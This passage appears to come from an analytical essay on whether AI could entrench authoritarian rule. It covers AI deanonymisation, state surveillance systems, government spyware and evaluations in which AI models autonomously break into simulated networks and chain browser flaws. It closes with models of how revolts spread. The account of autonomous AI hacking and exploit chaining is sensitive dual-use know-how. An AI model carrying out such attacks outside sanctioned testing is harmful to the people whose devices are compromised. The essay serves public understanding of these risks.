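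Models can also imitate the people they recognise. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write comments in the style of Reddit users, giving it only a username and a forum. It then attributed at least one of its own imitations to the real user for 45% of the accounts that it knew well and had already identified from real comments. A secret police force could perhaps forge a dissident's posts this way, though the dissident could also claim that real posts were forgeries.

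### Guessing what people never disclosed

A government may care less about a writer's name than about their religion, politics or sexuality. People often reveal these without stating them. A writer who mentions fasting last month has probably revealed their religion, just as one who complains about a particular tram line has revealed their city.

Robin Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models could infer location, occupation and income from what people wrote online. Researchers have since automated more of the process. Lermen and colleagues describe AutoProfiler, a system of four cooperating AI agents. Its developers report 85–92% accuracy in extracting personal attributes from posts written under invented names.

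AI can also infer private traits from photographs. In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski trained a program on pictures from a dating site, and it could tell gay men from straight men in about 80% of cases, against about 60% for human judges. But half of the men in the test were gay. In the general population, where far fewer men are gay, most of the men such a program picked out would be straight. Critics argued that the program relied more on grooming and styling than on facial features. If so, people could avoid detection by changing how they look.

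### What governments already use

Beyond experiments, there is evidence of how police forces and armies have used AI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) drew on audits, leaked screenshots, procurement notices, tribunal testimony and journalism to compare six AI systems.

| System and place | What it does | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform, Xinjiang, China | Combines biometric, medical, location and communications data | Police used it to pick out Uyghurs for detention |
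| Sfera, Moscow | Recognises faces in the metro | Police detained 141 people for taking part in protests, as of 2022 |
| Lavender, Gaza | Suggests people as military targets | Analysts spent about 20 seconds checking a target |
| Live facial recognition vans, United Kingdom | Look for suspects among passers-by | Police operators have wide discretion |
| Flock Safety, United States | Reads number plates in over 6,000 cities | Officers often gave vague reasons for their searches |
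| SlimmeCheck, Amsterdam | Looked for fraud in welfare applications | The city scrapped it after audits found bias |

The Xinjiang system comes closest to what the lock-in argument describes, yet its decisions are fairly crude. The cameras use advanced image recognition, but Sania and colleagues report that simple rules determine whom the police detain. Officials enter some of the information themselves, such as whether a resident has donated to a mosque. Mass detention therefore required a lot of data and police who were willing to act on bad reasons, but not an AI that understands people.

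Moscow introduced Sfera as a convenient way to pay for the metro, but police then used it to find protesters. Just before major holidays, they also arrested people who had been at earlier protests, even though no new protest had begun. This use of a payment system for political policing fits the argument about cheap surveillance.

Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* describes individual cases in Russia. Police arrested Yevgeny Yesenov at his flat the day after a rally in 2021. This was the first Russian case in which video analysis led to arrests. A court sentenced him to four years in a penal colony, and he got parole after a year and a half. Yuri, a pensioner in Astrakhan, wrote "No to War" on buildings in red marker. The authorities identified him from surveillance footage and restricted his freedom for three years.

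Global Voices also reports that a court sentenced a 15-year-old girl, Sonya, to 70 hours of compulsory labour for writing the opposition leader Navalny's name on a bus stop. This case is weaker evidence about AI because officers from an anti-extremism unit were already monitoring the district.

Russian police can search old footage for someone who wasn't a suspect when the camera filmed them. Global Voices, citing a book by the journalist Andrei Zakharov, reports that Moscow had more than 220,000 video devices connected to one storage and processing centre in 2023. People there have reason to worry about what they did last year as well as what they are doing now.

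Democracies use these tools too. Sania and colleagues class four of the six countries behind the systems in the table as democracies: the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Israel, whose army used Lavender. *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026), by the campaign group Privacy International, takes its examples of authoritarian facial recognition from Brazil, Israel and the occupied Palestinian territories, and the United Kingdom. Amsterdam is the encouraging exception, because officials tested their system, published the results and abandoned it when it performed worse than the existing method.

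None of the six systems uses a language model to read a whole city's messages. Some government may be doing this secretly, but the public evidence is about faces, number plates and official records. Sania and colleagues gathered most of their sources in July and August 2025 and looked only for English material, so they could have missed newer or less publicised systems.

### What sellers and officials claim

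Companies have reason to exaggerate what their surveillance products can do because they want to sell them, and a police state benefits if people think it sees everything. Russian state media write that Moscow has moved well beyond an ordinary "smart city", a city that uses sensors and software to run its services. Global Voices describes the Chinese version as involving real-time monitoring of almost every part of urban life. Both accounts describe an ambition, and the arrests in Moscow show only that some of it works.

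The same caution applies to cameras that supposedly detect Uyghurs. Some of the sources that Sania and colleagues cite are about patents and marketing, which don't show how often the software is right. The Xinjiang police also treated facial expressions and even changes in skin pores as signs of criminality. Sania and colleagues call this arbitrary, but police can use such signs to send someone to a camp even if the signs reveal nothing real about that person.

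There is better evidence that the equipment is spreading. Global Voices cites February 2026 research by the rights group Article 19, which found that Iran relies heavily on Chinese technology to control the internet. It also cites an investigation by Le Monde and Forbidden Stories, which found that Iran had acquired FindFace, a Russian facial recognition system. Up to 80% of the cameras in use in Russia in 2024 came from China. Governments can evidently use these tools without inventing them, but a purchase doesn't show how many cameras work or whether anyone has connected them.

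### What stays out of reach

Facial recognition needs a usable picture of a face. A camera high on a pole may capture only a few dozen pixels of someone across the street, and darkness, rain or a scarf can obscure most of those. AI can sharpen the image, but only by inventing plausible detail, so the result may not match the person's real face. Police can sometimes still identify the person by following them from one camera to the next until they pass a better one, or by checking which phones were nearby.

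Records in separate databases are also less useful than they look. A hospital, a tax office and a phone company may each hold records on the same person but use different identity numbers, and officials may be unwilling to share. Some of the information is wrong. Sania and colleagues mention reports that American police databases are routinely inaccurate or out of date. Language models make it easier to match messy records, but only after someone has given them access to both sets.

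That barrier is partly political, so a determined government can remove it. A 2022 Russian law restricts how organisations handle biometric data but exempts the police and intelligence services. Moscow has been combining data from different agencies for years. Citizens keep some of the old protection in countries where agencies may not legally share records, even if the software is excellent.

Unrecorded conversations are harder for a government to monitor. If two people leave their phones at home and walk through a park, a camera may show that they met but will rarely show what they said. The government could still send an informant, as the Stasi did, but it would need one for every conversation. Most people carry their phones, however, and if the government could hack one of them, it could record the whole conversation.

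## Automated hacking, and whether any device can stay private

A government that could break into almost any phone could hear conversations that cameras miss and read messages that encryption would otherwise protect. The lock-in argument assumes that AI will make this possible.

Hacking also lets a government monitor people who have left the country, even though it has few cameras or informants abroad and can't order a foreign phone company to hand over records. In 2018 researchers found signs of Pegasus, spyware sold to governments, on the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident living in Canada. He had been exchanging private messages with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, whom Saudi agents killed in Istanbul that October.

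Governments can also use AI to follow exiles without hacking them. Harrison and Wisniak (2026) warn in *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression* that AI agents can identify anonymous activists abroad and work out who knows whom, though they admit such cases are very hard to document. They also cite reports that Egypt used an AI system to scan several platforms, including WhatsApp, for 26 kinds of content such as calls for protest. WhatsApp encrypts private chats end to end, so such a system could read them only with access to someone's phone or help from a person in the chat. Much of what it scans is probably public posts and messages in large groups that an informer can join.

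### Spyware before automation

Governments that can't write their own spyware can buy it. The best-known seller is NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes Pegasus. It says it deals only with governments. Most of the public evidence about its customers' targets comes from a few groups that examine phones, often after Apple has warned their owners of an attack.

Serbia is the best-documented recent case. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, confirmed in *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* that someone had infected the iPhone of a member of Serbia's student protest movement with Pegasus. The SHARE Foundation, which worked on the case, knew of at least 14 people in the student movement, civil society and parliament who had received spyware warnings from Apple. In October 2026 Citizen Lab reported that Pegasus had also infected the phone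 of Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of the students.

Paganini (2026) reports in *Pegasus and NoviSpy Used Against Serbian Protesters* that activists also faced a second program, NoviSpy. Amnesty International had described it in December 2024, after finding that the authorities had installed it on people's phones while those people were with the police. Two months later Amnesty reported that Serbian police had unlocked a student protester's Android phone using equipment from the company Cellebrite and previously unknown flaws. Breaking into a phone is easier for police who are holding it than for someone who has to reach it from another country.

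Keeping a phone updated doesn't always protect it. SecurityWeek's *Paragon 'Graphite' Spyware Linked to Zero-Click Hacks on Newest iPhones* covers two journalists in Europe whose iPhones Citizen Lab examined in 2025. Paragon's Graphite spyware had until recently been able to break into fully updated iPhones without the owner tapping anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Journalists Targeted by Paragon Spyware, Citizen Lab Confirms*, the flaw was in how the iPhone processed a photo or video shared through a link, and Apple dealt with it in iOS 18.3.1.

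Citizen Lab has also found attackers using targeted advertisements to install spyware from another company, Candiru, on devices at the broadcaster Al Jazeera. This too required no action from the owners. Buyers of spyware want to reach a particular person's phone, and advertising companies are good at picking out one phone among millions.

The prices explain why governments chose their targets carefully. In 2016 the New York Times reported that NSO charged a $500,000 set-up fee and then $650,000 to hack ten iPhones. At $65,000 per phone, hacking a million people would have cost $65 billion. The figures are old and a bulk buyer would surely have got a discount, but at anything like these prices spyware is practical only against selected targets. Consistent with this, the known victims are mostly journalists, politicians and activists. There are certainly others, because spyware is found only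 on phones that someone examines.

### What AI systems can break into

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can attack simulated computer networks without human help. It gives a model a way into the network and a goal, then counts how often the model reaches that goal.

| Simulated network | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, first results | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
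| The Last Ones, May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to finish it, though it completed 22 steps on average. The model failed to complete Cooling Tower, an attack on an industrial control system, in that evaluation, but Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that it later succeeded.

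Both networks were easy targets in that they had weaknesses for the model to find, nobody was defending them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. From its first results, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

AISI meant Zero Energy to be much harder, and spent five months building it with modern protections and no deliberate route for an attacker. The models had to gain administrative control of the part of the network that held a fictional company's research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's two Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models devised experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

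GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Headlines about a break-in within "five hours" seem to describe one of the faster runs. The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, which is strong evidence of reliability in this test, since a model with a 75% success rate would succeed twelve times out of twelve only about 3% of the time.

AISI also found problems with the test. It had turned off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no people responding to attacks. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because more money or better tools could improve them. That is a fair description of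 the models' skill, but the missing defenders and the configuration mistake made the task easier.

OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety rules. According to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026), a model at this level can develop and carry out new attack strategies against protected targets on its own. The researchers thought the Zero Energy results supported that rating for both Astra models. The rating describes what a model can do without its safeguards, so it doesn't mean that any customer can use Astra this way.

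Safeguards matter less once people can download similar models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, citing AISI, says that open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers, are four to six months behind the best ones. In 2025 AISI had put the gap at six to ten months. The centre expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. A government that American companies refuse to serve may therefore have to wait less than a year for a similar model.

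It may not need much money either. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives the cost of one long attempt to hack an AISI network as about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices are per attempt, so a cheaper model may cost more per success if it fails more often.

### From company networks to phones

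An attacker inside a company network can spend hours trying one computer after another. Someone attacking a phone usually has to break in from outside, through something the phone accepts from strangers, such as a message or a web page. Phones also keep apps apart in "sandboxes", so taking over the browser doesn't automatically give access to the messages. A failed attempt may crash an app and leave traces for an investigator. Success on Zero Energy is therefore weak evidence of how often a model could get into a phone unnoticed.

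Work on browsers and operating systems provides more direct evidence. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks. An intruder might use one flaw to take control of a web page, for example, but would then need others to get out of the browser and into the rest of the device.

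Anthropic published more examples that October. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026), an unreleased model combined four flaws in Chrome into an exploit (attack code) that could run programs on a Mac as soon as the user opened a web page. Another exploit let a website read data from other sites where a Safari user was logged in. A third copied photos from a locked Android phone, but the attacker needed to have the phone and plug in a cable.

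These demonstrations all took place in the lab, and the makers had been told about the flaws beforehand. Outsiders can check that Apple and Google credited Anthropic with some of the fixes, but not how much of the work the model did alone, because Anthropic mentions "little human involvement" without describing what people did at each step.

Other companies have had similar results, which makes Anthropic's account easier to believe. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) describes how the security company XBOW, with AI assistance, took six days to build a Chrome exploit valued at $250,000. Mediasat's *OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to find about 35 flaws in Apple devices* (2026) reports that the security firm Calif used OpenAI's model to find those flaws across Apple's products. Some could in theory let a malicious website take over an iPhone.

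Criminals have also started to use AI for this. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) reports that Google found a zero-day exploit for a web administration tool and helped the tool's maker fix the flaw before a planned mass attack. Google inferred AI's involvement from the style of the code, which included an invented severity score. The same report describes PROMPTSPY, an Android program that sends a description of the phone's screen to an AI model and gets back instructions on where to tap. This could save attackers labour after a break-in, because they wouldn't have to operate each phone by hand. Google's chief threat analyst says similar programs exist but are mostly experimental.

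AI can find flaws in phone software and turn them into working attacks. A government that wanted secret access to millions of phones would also have to make the attack work on many models and versions, deliver it, collect the data and avoid detection. It would have to repeat much of this work whenever a manufacturer fixed a flaw. No published test has covered the whole process.

### How long a secret flaw lasts

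Each attack gives someone a chance to notice the flaw it uses. Suppose that every use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the flaw, and that the maker then repairs every phone immediately. An attacker could use such a flaw against about 10,000 targets on average, which is 1 divided by the chance of exposure per use. The number would vary widely from flaw to flaw, and half of them would be exposed within about 6,900 uses.

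In a country with 50 million phones, the government would need about 5,000 flaws of this kind to get into each phone once. Keeping access is harder, because some spyware disappears when the owner restarts the phone. If the government had to reinfect each phone weekly, 10,000 uses of one flaw would cover only about 190 people for a year.

The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, and nobody outside the spy agencies and spyware companies can say what the real number is. The chance of exposure also varies from target to target. A student leader who has had a warning from Apple may take her phone to Citizen Lab, but someone with no interest in politics probably never will. If the chance is 1 in 100 among activists, a flaw can be used on only about 100 of them before the flaw is exposed. A government might therefore get more use out of a flaw by avoiding its most careful opponents.

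The calculation also treats the risk of detection in each attack as independent, which understates the attacker's overall risk. The two journalists' phones that were infected with Graphite had contacted the same server. Once investigators know about such a server, they can look for other phones that have contacted it.

Somebody else may also find the flaw without seeing an attack. This happened with PHP, a language used to build websites, when researchers at the company Wiz independently found the same bugs as Calif. Suppose a government attacks 1,000 phones a month, and its attacks have about a 10% chance per month of exposing the flaw. If other researchers have another 10% chance of finding it each month, the average number of phones the government reaches falls from 10,000 to about 5,000. AI probably makes other researchers more likely to find the flaw, because defenders can run the same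 searches as attackers.

Slow repairs help the attacker much more. Suppose the government keeps attacking after someone exposes the flaw, and all phones receive the repair together after a delay. The total is then about 10,000 plus the number of phones attacked during the delay:

| Phones attacked per day | Repair after 1 day | After 7 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,100 | 10,700 | 13,000 |
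| 10,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 | 310,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 million | about 7 million | about 30 million |

The 10,000 limit hardly matters to a government that can attack a million phones a day. The attacks would become public almost at once, but a dictator who already admits to watching everyone might not mind. If fixing the flaw took a month, the government could still break into most of the phones in a medium-sized country, and a single break-in would be enough to copy a phone's old messages. Automation may therefore be more useful for fast, obvious mass hacking than for years of secret surveillance.

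### The case for the defenders

A single repair protects every phone that installs it, so defenders don't have to secure each device separately. This is the idea behind Project Glasswing. Instead of releasing Mythos Preview to the public, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar models. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* lists Apple, Google and Microsoft among the participants and reports that Anthropic donated $100 million in free use of the model.

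This kind of work has led to some fixes. Kumari reports in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* that Google fixed 62 Chrome flaws that Anthropic had found, 13 of which could let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox. Calif says that Apple fixed many of the flaws Calif reported as soon as Apple heard about them. An attacker who had been saving any of those flaws can no longer rely on them.

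How much this helps depends on whether software runs out of flaws. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021) that a modern application generally contains hundreds if not thousands of bugs, and that some vulnerabilities will always remain. He wrote that before AI could search for them this quickly. Thai Duong, who runs Calif, expects things to get worse before they get better. Infobae's *Investigadores descubren 35 vulnerabilidades en iPhone y Mac utilizando GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) quotes him as saying that it may be possible to remove many bugs in six months to a year, once models can write repairs on their own. This is an informed guess, but programmers will keep adding code that contains new bugs.

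Programmers can also prevent whole classes of flaws. Many attacks exploit errors that let a program read or write memory it shouldn't touch. Memory-safe programming languages, such as Rust, rule out most of these errors. Google began writing more of Android's new code in such languages, and the share of Android's security flaws that involve memory fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024.

Memory-safe languages would have blocked parts of the Chrome attack that Anthropic described, which began by corrupting memory. They would not have blocked Paragon's way into iPhones or the zero-day that Google found criminals planning to use. Both relied on mistakes in the program's logic, and memory-safe languages don't prevent logic mistakes such as trusting the wrong person.

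Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program does what its specification says. Researchers in Australia did this in 2009 for seL4, the small core of an operating system. It has about 10,000 lines of code, while a phone's software has many millions. AI might greatly reduce the work such proofs take. Even then, a proof would not catch mistakes in the specification, and it assumes that the chip works as described.

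People at high risk can also make their iPhones harder to hack with Apple's Lockdown Mode, which turns off features that attackers often exploit. *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026) reports that in early November 2026 Calif posted a video that purported to show an attack on an iPhone 18 Pro with Lockdown Mode on, but had published no technical details several days later. Later press accounts disagree about how much of the protection Calif bypassed. Mediasat describes code that removes it, while Infobae says the code evades certain protections. Duong still recommends Lockdown Mode because it stops many other attacks.

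New hardware protections can also be bypassed. MacTech's *Security researchers say they have discovered a new way* (2026) reports that Calif got around some of Apple's most advanced security technology on a Mac, using techniques it had learned while testing an early version of Mythos. The attack combined two bugs with several other techniques. Protections like these don't make a device impossible to hack, but they force an attacker to find more flaws for each attack, which gives defenders more chances to block it by fixing a flaw.

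### Old phones and late updates

The defenders' case works best for people who can afford a recent phone and install updates. Many attacks don't need a zero-day. In November 2026 the security firm Sekoia described attackers who planted code on websites their targets were likely to visit. The code checked each visitor's phone and chose a suitable attack. A fix already existed for every flaw it used, so fully updated phones were safe.

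The Serbian student may have been caught the same way. Infosecurity Magazine's *Pegasus Zero-Click Exploit Infects Serbian Student Activist's iPhone* reports that Citizen Lab believed Apple had fixed the vulnerability in iOS 18.4.1, released in April 2025. The signs of infection date from December 2025 and January 2026. If Citizen Lab is right, an update that had been available for about eight months would have stopped Pegasus.

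Manufacturers sometimes repair older devices. The Hacker News' *Apple Backports Fix for Exploited CoreGraphics Flaw to Older iPhones and iPads* (2026) reports one such repair, for a flaw that attackers may already have used against specific people. But support eventually ends, and cheap Android phones often lose it early. Someone who can't afford a new phone is then left with one that won't get fixes for flaws discovered afterwards.

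AI could make it more dangerous to delay installing security updates. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw that was fixed, then work out how to attack phones that don't have the update yet. This used to take skilled people days or weeks. The National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to install security updates within hours. Most people don't update their phones that quickly, and some turn updates off because mobile data is expensive.

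A government doesn't have to hack everyone to read most conversations, because a group chat is only as private as its least secure phone. If 10% of phones are open to attack and owners join groups at random, a ten-person chat has a 65% chance of including at least one vulnerable phone, and a thirty-person chat has a 96% chance. Groups that choose their members carefully can lower this risk, but large movements can't inspect everyone's phone.

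### When a government doesn't need to hack

A government that controls the phone networks and the law can often get its citizens' messages without finding any software flaws. Since September 2025, for example, Russian law has required sellers to preinstall Max, a messenger made by the Russian company VK, on new phones and tablets. Max doesn't use end-to-end encryption by default, so the company can hand over readable messages when the security services demand them.

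The government has also made the alternatives worse. In August 2025 the communications regulator began restricting voice calls on WhatsApp and Telegram. In February 2026 WhatsApp said the authorities had tried to block it completely to push people onto the state-backed app. A Russian who wants to talk to her child's school or her landlord may have to use Max even if she doesn't trust it.

Installing Max isn't the same as hacking the phone, because the sandbox normally keeps Max from reading messages in Signal, an encrypted messenger. The owner may still give Max access to her contacts, location or microphone. Other required apps have been more intrusive. In 2017 police in parts of Xinjiang ordered residents to install JingWang, an app that searched their phones for forbidden files. Police could stop people in the street to check that they had it.

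Governments can also use app stores to weaken privacy. Apple removed WhatsApp and Signal from its Chinese store in April 2024 on the government's orders, and most iPhone owners have no easy way to install apps from anywhere else. Control over updates could be more serious. If a government can order a phone maker to add secret access through an update, people who update promptly will get it first. The government could also block foreign companies' updates, leaving old flaws for its hackers to exploit. Both would be easier where domestic companies make most of the phones.

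A big disadvantage of compulsion for rulers is that people can see much of it. Someone who knows the police can read Max will be careful about what she writes there, but she won't guard against spyware she doesn't know is on her phone. So a government that wants to know what its opponents really think may still want to hack them, even after banning every encrypted app.

Democracies are also arguing about access to encrypted data. In early 2025 newspapers reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud backups. Apple stopped offering the strongest protection for those backups to new users in Britain. In August American officials said Britain had dropped the demand, but within weeks there were reports of a new order limited to British users. In the European Union, governments spent years arguing over a proposal that could have made messaging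 companies scan private messages for images of child abuse. Their common position of November 2025 left out compulsory scanning.

Supporters of giving police access to encrypted messages want to catch criminals, and encryption does help some criminals hide. Security experts usually object that a way in for the police is also a flaw that someone else could find. Better hacking AI strengthens this objection. A later government would also inherit the access, and could read people's messages without buying spyware or using up secret flaws.

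Public opposition can stop a government from requiring an app. In December 2025 India's government told manufacturers to preload a state security app on every new phone, then withdrew the order within days after opposition politicians and privacy groups objected. Russians have much less chance of getting such an order withdrawn.

None of these powers reaches exiles directly, because Moscow can't require phones sold in Berlin to carry particular apps. But an exile may have to use Max to talk to his mother if it is the only messenger that works reliably on her phone. The security services could then read his side of the conversation without hacking either phone.

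## Why opposition needs secrets, and when it does not

A government that could read every message in the country might still face a revolt. The lock-in argument assumes that opposition needs secrets. A plot by six army officers does, but it is much less clear that a crowd of a hundred thousand people does, because they can hardly hide and most of them don't want to.

### Plans, identities and opinions

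People who oppose a government may be hiding their plans, their identity or their opinions. Plotters hide the hour at which they intend to seize a television station, and the writer of a banned newsletter hides her name. A clerk who praises the president at work and curses him at home has no plan, and everyone in the office knows her name, but she could lose her job if her real opinion became known.

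| Kind of opposition | Secret plan | Hidden identities | Hidden opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup | Essential until it begins | Essential until it begins | Essential, because plotters must seem loyal |
| Underground network | Essential for each operation | Essential for as long as the network lasts | Essential, because members must seem ordinary |
| Strike | Useful early on | Useful to the first organisers | Harmful, because workers need to know who agrees |
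| Street crowd | Often there is no plan | Useful | Harmful, because protesters need to know who agrees |

A coup needs the most secrecy. The plotters usually work for the ruler, so he can arrest them within hours of learning of the plot, and they have no crowd to hide in.

An underground network, such as a group that prints leaflets or shelters fugitives, has to keep its members' names secret for years. *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression* (Schneier, 2018) shows how hard that could be, using the example of a legal group. An American hears that children are being taken from their parents at the border, visits an immigrants' rights website, joins its mailing list and gets an invitation to a local meeting. Each step leaves a record, and cameras can read her number plate on the way to the meeting and scan her face at the door. A dictator's police could list her as a member before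 she had decided whether to join.

A strike works only if the employer notices it, so strikers can't keep it secret. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, points out that being one of only a few strikers is risky, so workers pay close attention to how many others have committed to striking. Organisers may want to sound out colleagues quietly first, but at some point the workers have to tell each other whether they will strike.

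A street crowd may not need a plan, and if it has organisers, they normally announce the time and place. The people in it still benefit from being hard to identify. Granovetter assumes that joining a riot gets safer as the riot grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one person. Facial recognition weakens this protection but doesn't remove it, because the police still have to punish the people they identify. If they can jail 500 people, a protester's risk of being jailed is 50% in a crowd of 1,000 and 1% in a crowd of 50,000.

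AI could change that by making people easier to punish. In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, Schneier and Penney (2026) expect AI systems to notice minor offences and fine people immediately. If a government could automatically fine all 50,000 protesters, or block their bank cards, they would have little safety in numbers.

### Why revolts take everyone by surprise

Before people can join a crowd of strangers who share their views, they have to find out that the strangers share them. This is difficult when fear or pressure leads people to say things in public that they do not believe, which is called preference falsification. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran uses preference falsification to explain how a ruler who looks secure can lose power in weeks.

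In Kuran's model, people choose which side to support in public. They care how others will treat them, and the more supporters a side has, the better it can reward them. People also dislike pretending. They ignore their own effect on the outcome, because one person among millions has almost none. Those who hate the government most find pretending hardest, so they are the first to switch to the opposition.

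Kuran works through an example in which nobody openly opposes the government at first. If people expect less than 20% of the country to side with the opposition, too few find it worthwhile to join, and support drops back to zero. If they expect more than 20%, enough people join to raise expectations further, others follow, and eventually everyone sides with the opposition. In terms of the marble in the bowl, the rim is at 20%. (The percentages give influential people more weight, so a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote village.)

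In another of Kuran's examples, so few people privately want change that no shift in expectations could start a revolt. The two countries would look the same to a visitor, because nobody is protesting in either.

This would explain why people with a great deal at stake have failed to see revolutions coming. In September 1977, the CIA judged the Shah of Iran very secure, 16 months before he fled. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution against him, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Early in 1917, Lenin predicted in a speech in Switzerland that his generation would die before revolution came to Russia, but the tsar fell within weeks.

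Better police work might not have helped. Before the French Revolution of 1789, according to Kuran, specialised police watched virtually every part of society, and they were so confident of controlling crowds that they tolerated small riots. They could see that rioters kept within accepted limits, but not how many people would join a revolt once it seemed safe. An AI system that read private messages might have revealed some of this, but many people have probably never written down, or even asked themselves, what they would do if the police line broke.

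Kuran's theory is hard to test, because one can explain almost any sudden collapse by pointing to hidden discontent. Some of his evidence about Iran comes from accounts people gave after the Shah fell. Kuran notes that people then have reason to exaggerate how early they turned against the old regime. Others may have changed their minds during the revolution instead of revealing what they had always thought. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse* (2019) tests the theory with computer simulations, which can show whether the mechanism works as described but not what Iranians privately thought in 1977.

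### A hundred people in a square

Granovetter's example of a riot shows how much can depend on a few people. He imagines 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others they must see rioting before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees this and joins, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and soon all 100 are rioting.

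Now suppose the police arrest the person with threshold 0 that morning. The lowest remaining threshold is 1, so nobody starts the riot, even though the other 99 people are as angry as before. Granovetter makes a similar point by replacing the person who has threshold 1 with someone who has threshold 2. The first person still breaks the window, but nobody joins in.

He writes the general rule as an equation:

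*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]

Here *r*(*t*) is the share of people rioting at step *t*, and *F* gives the share whose thresholds are no higher than *r*(*t*). If 60% are rioting now, everyone with a threshold of 60% or less will be rioting at the next step. The riot stops growing when a step adds nobody.

A ruler who can read messages could prevent the riot of 100 with a single arrest, but that riot is unusually easy to stop because there is exactly one person at each threshold. Suppose instead that there are 1,000 people, ten at each threshold from 0 to 99. The police would then have to arrest all ten people with threshold 0 to prevent the riot. If they arrest only nine, the tenth still breaks a window, the ten people with threshold 1 join him, then everyone with a threshold of up to 11 joins, and then all the rest.

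If the authorities have a 50% chance of catching each of the ten people at threshold 0, they will catch all ten only about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% they succeed 35% of the time, and at 99% they succeed 90% of the time, so going from 90% to 99% more than doubles their chance of success. In a larger population with 100 people at threshold 0, they would succeed only 37% of the time even at 99%.

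The police also have to know whom to look for, and they can't find out just by reading people's opinions. Granovetter warns that two people with the same threshold for joining in may have quite different politics, because a threshold reflects everything a person stands to gain or lose. For example, a bored teenager may break the first window while a lifelong dissident with three children stays at home.

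Arrests also leave the rest of the crowd in place. Suppose the person whose threshold was 0 in the example of 100 people is in jail, and then bread doubles in price or a policeman kills a child. Everyone becomes slightly readier to act, so each threshold falls by one. The person who needed to see one rioter now needs to see none and starts the riot, and the other 98 follow. Nobody planned this, so the police had no message to intercept.

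A shock can also put people on the street for reasons other than protest. Suppose the police have arrested the ten people with thresholds from 0 to 9, and ten strangers are queueing noisily for bread. Someone with a threshold of 10 may mistake them for protesters and join in, and the other 89 people will follow. Kuran describes something similar in Petrograd in February 1917, when people in food queues, locked-out factory workers, off-duty soldiers and women marching for Women's Day merged into a crowd that brought down the tsar within four days.

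A ruler who arrests more people can withstand a larger shock, so arrests make him somewhat safer. Arrests may also raise bystanders' thresholds by frightening them, or lower those thresholds by angering them. Granovetter takes thresholds as given, so his model can't be used to tell which effect is larger.

### Deciding without seeing the crowd

Unlike the people in Granovetter's square, who can count the rioters before they join, a citizen often has to decide at home, without knowing how many others will turn up or how many are needed. Economists study this problem with coordination games, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond 2013) analyses a game in which a regime falls only if enough citizens take part in an uprising. The citizens are unsure how well the regime could resist, and the regime can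 use propaganda to look stronger than it is.

A simpler version without propaganda shows the basic logic. Let θ (theta) be the share of citizens who would have to join for the uprising to succeed. Everyone wants the ruler gone, but each person's estimate of θ is slightly off. Each person who takes part gains 1 if the uprising succeeds and loses *c* whether or not it does. A citizen therefore joins if she thinks the chance of success is greater than *c*.

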